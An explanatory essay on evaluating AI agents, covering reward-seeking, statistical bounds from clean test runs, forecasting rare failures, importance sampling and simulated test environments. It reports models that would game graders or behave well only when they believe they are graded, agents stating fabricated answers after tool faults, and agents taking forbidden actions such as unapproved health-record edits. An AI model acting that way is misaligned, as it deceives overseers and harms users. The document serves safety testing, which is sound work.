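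This differs from reward-hacking, where a model earns high reward through actions that its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its software tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and therefore does the work properly. That model seeks reward without hacking. The distinction matters to testers because such a model would pass an ordinary test but might stop behaving well wherever it believes that nobody is grading.

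Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several AI organisations, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, helps to show why. In each batch of training, the weight of a behaviour (on a logarithmic scale) grows by

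κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far the rewards of those attempts lie above the average for the same task, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour therefore spreads quickly if it is already common and pays well.

Now suppose developers have 10,000 batches to divide equally among some number of environments. Each environment has a local skill that helps only there, and 10% of the first attempts in that environment show it. Reasoning about the grader appears in only 0.1% of attempts, but it helps everywhere. To keep things simple, let both have the same Ā, and count only the early push, before either share has changed much:

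| Environments | Batches for each | Push on each local skill | Push on reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The local skill is far ahead of reward-seeking with one environment and far behind with 1,000. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, the point where the two are equal would move from 100 environments to 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, has a similar trade-off. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The threshold for this is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against initial rarity.

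This calculation leaves out the other general strategies that compete with reward-seeking. Reading the customer's message carefully and checking whether a refund went through before trying again also work in every environment, so variety should favour these habits too. They are presumably far more common at the start than reasoning about graders. Reward-seeking gains on them only where it gets more reward, which is most likely where the reward is faulty and pleasing the grader scores higher than doing the task. If so, training on a thousand environments is much more worrying when they are carelessly graded than when they are graded well.

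### What researchers have observed so far

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in several saved versions of o3, a language model, from a single training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents had the two preferences swapped. If the copies' coding styles differ in the direction the graders supposedly prefer, the model is following the grader over the other authority.

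That difference grew from the early versions to the late ones. The late version's honesty, including whether it would break a promise to a supervisor to finish a task, also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to reward-hack, and the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

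This is evidence that more reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it does not show whether variety has an effect. The versions differed in how long they had trained, and the study did not compare narrow and wide training with equal resources. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

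There is better support for the kind of method the prediction uses to account for how traits spread. Apollo Research tested its framework on several training pipelines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares predicted and actual changes across 318 training runs and finds that a behaviour's starting share and its advantage under the reward together predict its spread better than the starting share alone. But such a method can be correct and still not show which trait will win in a particular mix of environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which discusses a wider family of such motivations, calls it "far from certain" that they will arise.

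On current evidence, keeping training narrow for fear of reward-seeking would be a mistake. Researchers have repeatedly produced the failure that narrow training causes, while the harm from more varied training is still mostly a prediction. Because of that possible harm, developers still have reason to check their graders before adding more environments, and to look for reward-seeking in partly trained versions of the model as well as the final one.

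### Keeping some kinds of condition out of training

Widening training also leaves fewer conditions for testing. If developers train the agent on every listed condition, a good score shows only that it can handle conditions it has practised, and staff can no longer find out how it handles unfamiliar ones.

The usual precaution, setting aside a random tenth of the examples, does not solve this. Suppose the shop has 1,000 practice conversations of 200 kinds, five of each kind. A kind is new to the agent only if all five of its conversations land in the random tenth, which has a probability of about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Across all 200 kinds, the chance that the test contains any unfamiliar kind is only about 0.2%. If staff instead set aside 20 whole kinds, the test still has 100 conversations, all of kinds the agent has never practised.

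A kind here means something like payment by instalments, a tool that the agent hasn't used, or a policy rule that it hasn't had to apply. Staff should choose kinds that differ from the training data in the same way they expect real surprises to. A shop that plans to add a new courier's tracking system next year learns more by withholding a tool than by withholding a colour of shoe. Staff also have to check that the shortcuts that work in training fail on the withheld kind. If the customers in the instalment tests were also returning their latest order, those tests would not have exposed the agent that always returns the latest order.

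A reward-seeking model could do well even on the withheld kinds of task, because pleasing the grader works on unfamiliar tasks too. Some of the tests therefore need a customer request that conflicts with what a grader appears to reward, as in the odd-number example.

The agent gets no practice at conditions withheld from its training. The shop can accept that for a harmless condition, such as an unusual form of address, but it would be reckless to release an agent that has never practised handling a timeout after a refund merely to keep that condition unseen for testing. Developers can instead train a trial version without such timeouts, test how it handles them, and then train the release version with them. The trial result shows how well the training recipe generalises, but the release version still needs its own tests because a retrained model can behave differently.

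Withheld kinds also run out. If the agent fails on one and developers add it to training, that kind no longer tests generalisation, even if they write fresh examples of it. A team that starts with 20 withheld kinds and moves four into training after each release will have none left after five releases, unless staff find new ones.

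## Calculating how many tests a safety claim needs

Once staff have decided which conditions to test, they have to decide how many conversations to run, which depends on what they want to claim afterwards. They can report that the agent passed all their tests without any calculation. To claim that it gives a wrong refund in at most one conversation in 100,000, they have to calculate how many tests they need, and 115 is far too few.

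### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of real conversations. Staff test it on n conversations that they draw at random from the mix customers produce, and no test affects another. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely. Staff can therefore work out the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

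(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this p the 95% upper confidence bound. It is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − p) is about −p for small p. This shortcut, the "rule of three", goes back to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that they stressed that seeing no bad events does not mean the risk is zero.

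If the shop's agent passes all 115 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.6%. At 20,000 conversations a day, it could still fail about 500 customers a day.

Staff can also start from the claim and solve for n, which gives n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p):

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures per million requests | Chance that 1,000 tests show one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
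| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 | 1% |

At the rate in the last row, a service with a million requests a day would produce ten failures daily. The 300,000 tests needed to support a claim of that rate can be run in about two days if each takes a minute and 100 run at a time. Checking the results is harder, because a person who spent two minutes on each transcript would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years.

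Published safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to eight of them. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, without a failure 73% of the time. The largest of the eight tests has 2,100 prompts, so a result with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. Seven of the eight are large enough to support a claim that it is below 1 in 100. These results are useful if developers report them as bounds, which takes no extra work.

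The 95% describes how often the procedure misleads, not the probability that this particular agent meets the claim, which also depends on how good such agents usually are. If a team tests five unacceptable versions in turn, each with a failure rate right at the bound, there is a 23% chance that at least one has a clean run.

An agent also has to be much safer than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing every test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 300,000, a third of the claimed 1 in 100,000, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests. For a 95% chance of passing them all, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 5.8 million. Staff can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the number of tests from about 300,000 to 474,000, but they have to decide this before they see the results. If they instead fix the failure and rerun the same tests,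 they are testing the agent on cases they have just tuned it to pass.

Showing that an agent meets several requirements at once also takes more tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which derives the same bound for software that reads financial documents, treats errors in amounts, currencies and account identifiers as separate risks. Developers who want to be 95% confident about all the risks at once can divide the 5% chance of error among them. If a shop's agent has ten forbidden actions, each gets 0.5%. Showing that the agent takes each action at most once in 100,000 conversations then requires about 530,000 clean tests, but the same tests can count towards all ten actions.

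### What breaks the bound

The formula is correct, but its assumptions rarely hold exactly for a set of tests that staff have put together themselves.

Tests whose results depend on each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose staff write 3,000 scenarios and have a language model reword each one 100 times, producing 300,000 tests. If the agent's success depends only on the scenario, they have just 3,000 independent results, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Wording usually matters somewhat, so the effective number of independent tests is between 3,000 and 300,000. Staff can't estimate it without measuring how often rewordings of the same scenario fail together.

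Repeated attempts at one task have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at documents in which AI developers report zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from many attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula. The paper also notes that "0%" without a number of tests doesn't establish that there were no failures; for example, four failures in 1,000 tests would round to 0%.

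The bound is also weaker if the mix of inputs in the tests differs from the mix in real use. About one in 200 of the shop's conversations involves an order paid for partly with a gift card. Suppose the agent mishandles one in 500 of these orders and makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If only one test in 2,000 has a gift-card order, the failure rate in the tests is 1 in a million, and 300,000 tests have a 74% chance of showing no failures. If the tests have no gift-card orders, the bound doesn't cover those orders, however many tests staff run. Replaying real conversations brings the test inputs closer to what customers send, though the number replayed still limits how rare a failure staff can expect to see.

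Staff may also miss failures that occur in the tests. If an automated grader catches 80% of each kind of failure, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), and a claim of 1 in 100,000 requires about 375,000 tests with no detected failures, up from 300,000. The problem is much worse if the grader always misses one kind of failure, because the tests then provide no bound on how often it occurs. For example, τ-bench's database check never detects that an agent started a return without the customer's confirmation.

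False alarms cause trouble too when the claimed rate is this low. A grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 will flag about 300 of the 300,000. Somebody has to read all of those before the shop knows whether the run had any real failures.

### 275 million miles before release, 271 million after it

The same formula set off a long-running argument about driverless cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. With each mile as a test, the number of miles without a death is

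n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

for 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

Even that assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a similar claim about injuries. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

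By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's 275 million. This doesn't settle RAND's question about deaths, because RAND's figure assumes there are none, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

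Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is an 82% reduction, or 841 fewer crashes. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95%, to about three where human drivers would have had 58. In a September 24 statement, Waymo presented the 841 fewer crashes as at least 841 people who avoided injury.

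In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reports a similar reduction in injury crashes over fewer miles. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. Results varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

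All of this evidence comes from deployment. Waymo's cars covered the 271 million miles on public streets after the company decided they could drive without anyone at the wheel, so the results could not have informed that decision. Other road users bore the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence. Waymo calls the comparison retrospective and bases each release on a separate "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

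The record also combines many versions of the software, while the zero-failure bound applies to one fixed system. The record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing cars has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next software update.

Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and the cities in this comparison get no appreciable snow. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore compatible with the trouble the cars had in closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions in those events, so a crash count would have missed them even if it had included freeways, much as a grader misses failures it doesn't check for.

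### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A clean run doesn't show how close the agent came to failing each test. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query well 99 times and badly once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to get more information from each test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which testers can estimate by asking the query many times.

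With more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise, because there are more chances to draw an unusually bad one. Jones and colleagues try to predict how fast. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but can take any value, while p must lie between 0 and 1. A line drawn through scores can therefore be extended without giving an impossible probability.

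They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, allows three shapes for the far end of such a distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Jones and colleagues rely mainly on how well the forecasts turn out to argue that language models have this shape. They also give a loose argument by analogy with the way models improve with more training, but theory alone does not establish the shape.

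To make a forecast, testers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries in use, the worst should lie near the score that only a share 1/n of queries exceeds. If Q is that score, then

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints the last step with log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it.) The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Staff test 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the tenth worst 1 in 10,000, and the eight in between happen to lie on the same line. The scores of those two are −1.53 and −2.22. The shares at or above them are 1/1,000 and 10/1,000, with logarithms −6.91 and −4.61. The slope is

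a = (−6.91 + 4.61) / (−1.53 + 2.22) ≈ −3.32

and b comes to about −11.98. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 11.98)/(−3.32) ≈ −0.14, which converts back to a probability of about 0.32. With the sign as printed, the forecast would have been above 0.99.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
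| 10,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 |

So even if staff have never seen a query fail more than one time in 100, they would have reason to expect that 100,000 customers will send at least one that fails about one time in three.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to represent testing and 90,000 to represent deployment, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high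 because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the others must have been off by an average of at least 3.5, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even an error this large could make little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Errors were clearly smaller with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

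Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per query. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but one in the larger set did, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

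A forecast of the worst query also differs from the zero-failure bound, which limits the average failure rate. The worst query matters most when a single bad answer could do great harm, or when a user who finds a weak spot can keep trying it. The average matters more to a shop worried about the total cost of wrong refunds. Failures can add up even if no query is especially bad. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it could be high even when every individual query looked fairly safe.

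All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because one generator produced both sets. The study varied only the number of queries and did not test what happens when the mix changes. If the shop fits its line to queries that staff wrote, the forecast applies to 100,000 more queries written by staff. Real customers write differently, and people trying to trick the agent change their approach when an attempt fails.

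The forecast can fail even when the mix is exactly right. Suppose one query in 5,000 is of a kind the agent nearly always gets wrong. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect the problem. Among queries from 100,000 customers, about 20 would be of that kind. The line is reliable only if the agent fails on the worst test queries for the same sort of reason as it fails on the worst queries in use.

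### Testing rare conditions more often

When staff already know that a rare condition is risky, they can use importance sampling. They test the condition far more often than it occurs in real use, then weight the results to correct for that. If a case makes up a share p of real use and a share q of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of p/q.

Suppose the shop's order system times out during a refund in one conversation in 1,000. If timeouts were as common in testing as in real use, 2,000 tests would include about two, with a 14% chance of including none. Staff instead run 1,000 tests with a timeout and 1,000 without. The agent fails in 50 of the timeout tests and in none of the others.

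The raw failure rate is 2.5%, which is far too high, since timeouts are 500 times as common in the tests as in the shop. A timeout result gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and an ordinary result 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimate is

(50 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 2,000 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000, which is about one customer a day. With the real mix, staff would have needed about a million tests to see 50 of these failures.

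Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed for timeouts only. Staff have run 1,000 tests of ordinary conversations without a failure, so by the rule of three, the failure rate in those conversations could still be as high as 0.3%, or 60 customers a day. Importance sampling gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate when nearly all failures occur in conditions that staff have identified, or when staff already have plenty of evidence about the other conditions.

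The weights also have to be right. If timeouts occur in one conversation in 100 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the timeout part of the estimate is ten times too low. Server logs can show how often timeouts occur, but finding out how many customers lie about a missing parcel is much harder. Searching for failures without keeping weights may turn up more of them, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

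Researchers who test driverless cars in simulation have used the method for years. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes earlier studies of lane changes and of following another car, and identifies the choice of which dangerous cases to favour as the critical part. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the test car to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when it was most likely to cause a crash. They weighted each crash by how likely those moves would be in normal traffic. They reported that this estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. The result depends on how well their model of normal traffic matches real drivers, because the weights come from that model.

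In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to a model's answers so that testers could measure small elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They first showed why one answer per query is not enough by sampling 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT from five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer across the 10,000 samples.

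Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues therefore made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) so that it refused less often. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. For example, if the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure.

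The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But if the unsafe version is so unsafe that it writes answers the original almost never would, most of the weights are close to zero and the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights. The team reduced this problem by blending the two models and by having the original finish answers that the unsafe version had started.

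The shop could use this method only with access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from a developer usually lack. The estimates also depend on an automated grader, and weighting does not correct for harmful answers that the grader misses. The experiments covered single answers from fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering, so it is unclear how well the method works on an agent's long conversations.

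Even a precise estimate for one query often doesn't hold when the query is reworded. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

They also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had some versions in each part. The forecasts therefore worked for new wordings of requests already in the test, which is easier than forecasting how a model will respond to requests that nobody thought to include.

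## Building simulated users, tools and records

All of these calculations count clean tests, and a clean test is evidence only if the agent could have failed it. Suppose a simulated customer asks the shop's agent for a refund that the policy forbids. The agent looks up the order, finds nothing because nobody put it in the test database, and apologises. A program that compares databases would record a pass because the agent paid no refund, but staff still don't know whether it would have paid one if it had found the order.

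Staff can avoid much of this by building the environment in an order that lets them test each part before adding the next. They first copy the tool definitions and permissions from the live system, then create the records, mock every tool that changes something, write the simulated customers, add faults, and finally write the checks that run after each conversation.

### Copying tools and permissions

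An agent learns what a tool does from its definition, which gives the tool's name, description, arguments and reply format. Small differences between the live definition and the test copy can hide failures. Suppose the live refund tool refunds the whole order when a call leaves out the amount, while the test copy returns an error. An agent that forgets the amount will see the error and correct itself in every test, then overpay customers after deployment. Generating the test definitions from the live ones, and regenerating them whenever the live ones change, is safer than writing them by hand.

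Permissions are easy to overlook because staff usually try out a tool from their own accounts. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a two-week trial of a new search tool that nearly went wrong in this way. Every agent's file named the new tool, and the tool returned correct results when Saxton called it directly. But when Saxton ran one job on the normal schedule, with only the permissions that scheduled jobs have, the agent couldn't use it. The agents' instructions told them to fall back on the old search tool, which they were allowed to use, so the trial would have measured the old tool while the output looked fine.

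A mismatch between test and live permissions can also make an agent look safer than it is. If the shop's test account can refund at most $50 and the live account has no limit, the tests can't show the agent overpaying by $500. A test account with too many permissions produces failures that couldn't happen with the live account, which wastes time but does no harm.

### Creating records that agree

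To test one return of an order paid for partly by gift card, the shop needs records of a customer, an order, two payments that add up to the order's price, and a delivery date inside the return window. The simulated customer also has to give the email address on the account. If any of these is wrong, the conversation may end before it reaches the refund. A script can create the records together so that they agree. Staff can then add the faulty records on their list, such as duplicates and missing addresses, and will know which faults are deliberate.

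Missing records can make an agent's tool calls invalid, as happened in tests that the software company Red Hat described in *Testing AI agents for malicious tool call generation with garak* (December 2, 2026). garak is an open-source program that looks for security weaknesses in language models, and its AgentBreaker module tries to get agents to misuse their tools. *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026), a summary by the AI-powered podcast AI in Testing Daily, reports that the tests covered customer support, travel booking and medical records. 84.6% of the tool calls were invalid with a limit of 10 requests, and 55.8% were invalid with a limit of 50. A missing patient or customer identifier accounted for 98.1% of the invalid calls.

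When calls in the 50-request runs returned valid data, the agents broke their policies 79% of the time. In one medical run, the agent saved a note to a health record without a clinician's approval.

An overall failure rate would have hidden much of this. As a rough calculation, suppose 79% of valid calls broke policy at both limits. Violations would then make up 12% of all calls at the lower limit (0.154 × 0.79) and 35% at the higher one (0.442 × 0.79). The same agents would look almost three times as safe in the shorter runs because more of their calls failed before they could do harm.

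Invalid calls also weaken a zero-failure bound. If 1,000 tests show no failures, but each depends on one call and 84.6% of those calls are invalid, only 154 tests count. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 1.9%. Staff should count the other 846 tests as untested, much as Baek and colleagues excluded criteria that a run never tested from their safety score. Staff can also catch the problem early by running a script that attempts the forbidden action in each test before any agent does. If the script can't pay out a forbidden refund, for example, the agent can't either, and the test needs repair.

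### Mocking tools that change something

Looking up an order changes nothing, so the agent can safely use a lookup tool on a copy of the database. Tools that issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails or book couriers need mocks. The simplest mock gives every call the same reply, such as "refund issued". But if the agent then checks the order, it will find no refund and may issue another, a failure caused by the mock. A better mock updates the test database, as τ-bench's tools do, so that later lookups show the refund. Staff then have to reset the database after each test so that changes made in one test don't affect the next.

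A language model can also generate the replies, sometimes by imitating records of past sessions. This is quicker than building a working copy of the order system, but each reply has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the model reports an order as delivered and then as in transit, and the agent gets confused, staff can't tell whether the agent is at fault.

All of these choices trade realism against isolation. A test that uses more of the real system can reveal more of that system's faults, but a mistaken call can also do more damage. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, argue for real components. They point out that an agent's reaction to a failed tool depends on exactly what the tool returns, and that ready-made error messages differ from real ones. Their environment has real files with real permissions, real databases and a local web server,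 all of which each run gets fresh in its own temporary folder. The agents can run only 24 commands, meant for reading and transforming data. (One of the 24 is Python, which can do much more than that, so a team testing a riskier agent would want stronger walls.)

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) instead gets realistic replies by running an agent with its real tools, recording the replies, and reusing them when the agent makes the same calls again. Once the agent departs from the recording, however, its later calls go to the live tools. That may be acceptable for a search tool, but with a refund tool the shop would be paying real refunds.

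For the shop, a sensible compromise is to run the real order software on invented records, with no connection to the bank, the courier or the email system. This would reveal a bug in how the software splits a refund between two cards, but staff would have to add a simulated fault to test what happens when the bank rejects the refund two days later.

### Writing simulated customers

Each simulated customer needs a short brief. For example, a brief could describe a customer named Marta who bought a coat in March, paid half by gift card and wants the full refund on her bank card. She doesn't know her order number but can find it in her email if the agent asks. She gets impatient when she has to repeat herself, and she stops once she has a clear answer or has sent ten messages.

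The brief should state what Marta wants and limit what she knows. If the model that plays her can also read the refund policy and the tool definitions, she may give the agent exactly the details it needs, in the right order, before it asks. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which leaked information inflated scores, and other work in which simulated users strayed from their goals over several turns. Staff can read a sample of transcripts and discard those in which the customer ignored the brief. They should decide which to discard without knowing whether the agent passed, because otherwise they may blame the customer only when the agent has failed.

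Even a simulated customer that sticks to its brief may not behave like a person, as Zhou and colleagues found when they replaced simulated customers with people. Alcobaça and colleagues describe two recent attempts to evaluate simulated users. SimulatorArena (2025) measures how closely ratings of AI assistants agree with human judgments on public tasks such as maths tutoring. RealUserSim (2026) bases its simulated users on how people behave in real conversations, then has a language model compare pairs of conversations in a kind of Turing test.

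A simulator could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. If the shop only wants to choose between two versions of its agent, it needs simulated customers that make the better version score higher, even if they are obviously not real people. If it wants to estimate how many refunds will go wrong next month, it also needs them to make the same requests and mistakes as real customers, about as often.

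### Adding faults

Once the tools work normally, staff can simulate faults by placing a small program between the agent and the tools to delay or change the replies. This doesn't require altering the agent or the tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes such a program for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The program reads each call, determines whether to apply a fault, passes the call on or holds it back, changes the reply if necessary, and records what it did.

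*ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs types of fault with likely causes, such as stale data with an inconsistent cache (a temporary copy of the data) and partial data with a cut-off reply. For the shop, stale data might show a parcel as not yet shipped although it left this morning, so the agent promises a cancellation that is no longer possible. Records might also conflict, with the order system listing a parcel as delivered while the courier's system lists it as in transit. The agent should notice the conflict and either tell the customer or ask a clerk.

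Staff also have to decide how often faults occur. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the chance of a fault to each tool step, so longer tasks run into more faults. At 10% per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault. The researchers use the same random seeds for every system they compare, which stops one system from looking better just because it had fewer faults.

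How often an agent states a wrong answer as fact depends heavily on the type of fault. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. Depending on the model, the agents reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs. When the agent lacked permission to read a file, this happened in only 15% of runs, and in 78% the agent failed honestly, usually by reporting that it couldn't get the data. In one case, an agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct total was 48,750. These were not the strongest models available in November 2026, and stronger ones may do better, but the difference between faults appeared in all four.

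A test environment whose only faults are timeouts and refusals would therefore miss the more dangerous kind, and could make a fix look better than it is. For the weakest of the five agents that Mazumder and Lia tested, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever fix they tried. This makes sense, because requesting an out-of-date record again usually returns the same record.

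Staff need the log of injected faults to check that each one happened. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the four faults could occur only when the agent called a particular tool, and they occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The researchers excluded the trials where the fault did not occur. Kaynar and colleagues' partial-data fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply had only one row to begin with. They kept those 84 runs in their results, so the 38% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low.

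### Checking the database as well as the conversation

Many teams have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent did well. This is easier to set up than τ-bench's method of comparing databases, but much less reliable.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared the two methods on 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The model judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a database change that the policy didn't allow. The judge passed at least 10 of those 11, including a smooth, polite conversation in which an airline agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel.

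A judge built on a stronger model passed six of the 11. When Im also gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations too. A simple rule with no model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. But 11 cases is a small sample, and a rule that missed one forbidden change in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. The rule would also pass a refund of the wrong amount, so the shop would still need to compare the full records.

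Red Hat had similar trouble with its grader, the language model Gemma 4 31B. AI in Testing Daily reports that the grader disagreed with the evidence in the database in 668 of 1,237 evaluations (54%). If both gave yes-or-no verdicts, random guessing would be expected to do slightly better. The documentation for garak's *agent breaker* suggests a possible reason. The function that asks a model for a verdict gives it the agent's text, the tool's name and details of the attack, but no database records.

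An agent can refuse a harmful request in its text while its tool calls carry out the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP*, a February 2026 paper that tested six leading models, found cases of this, according to TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers*.

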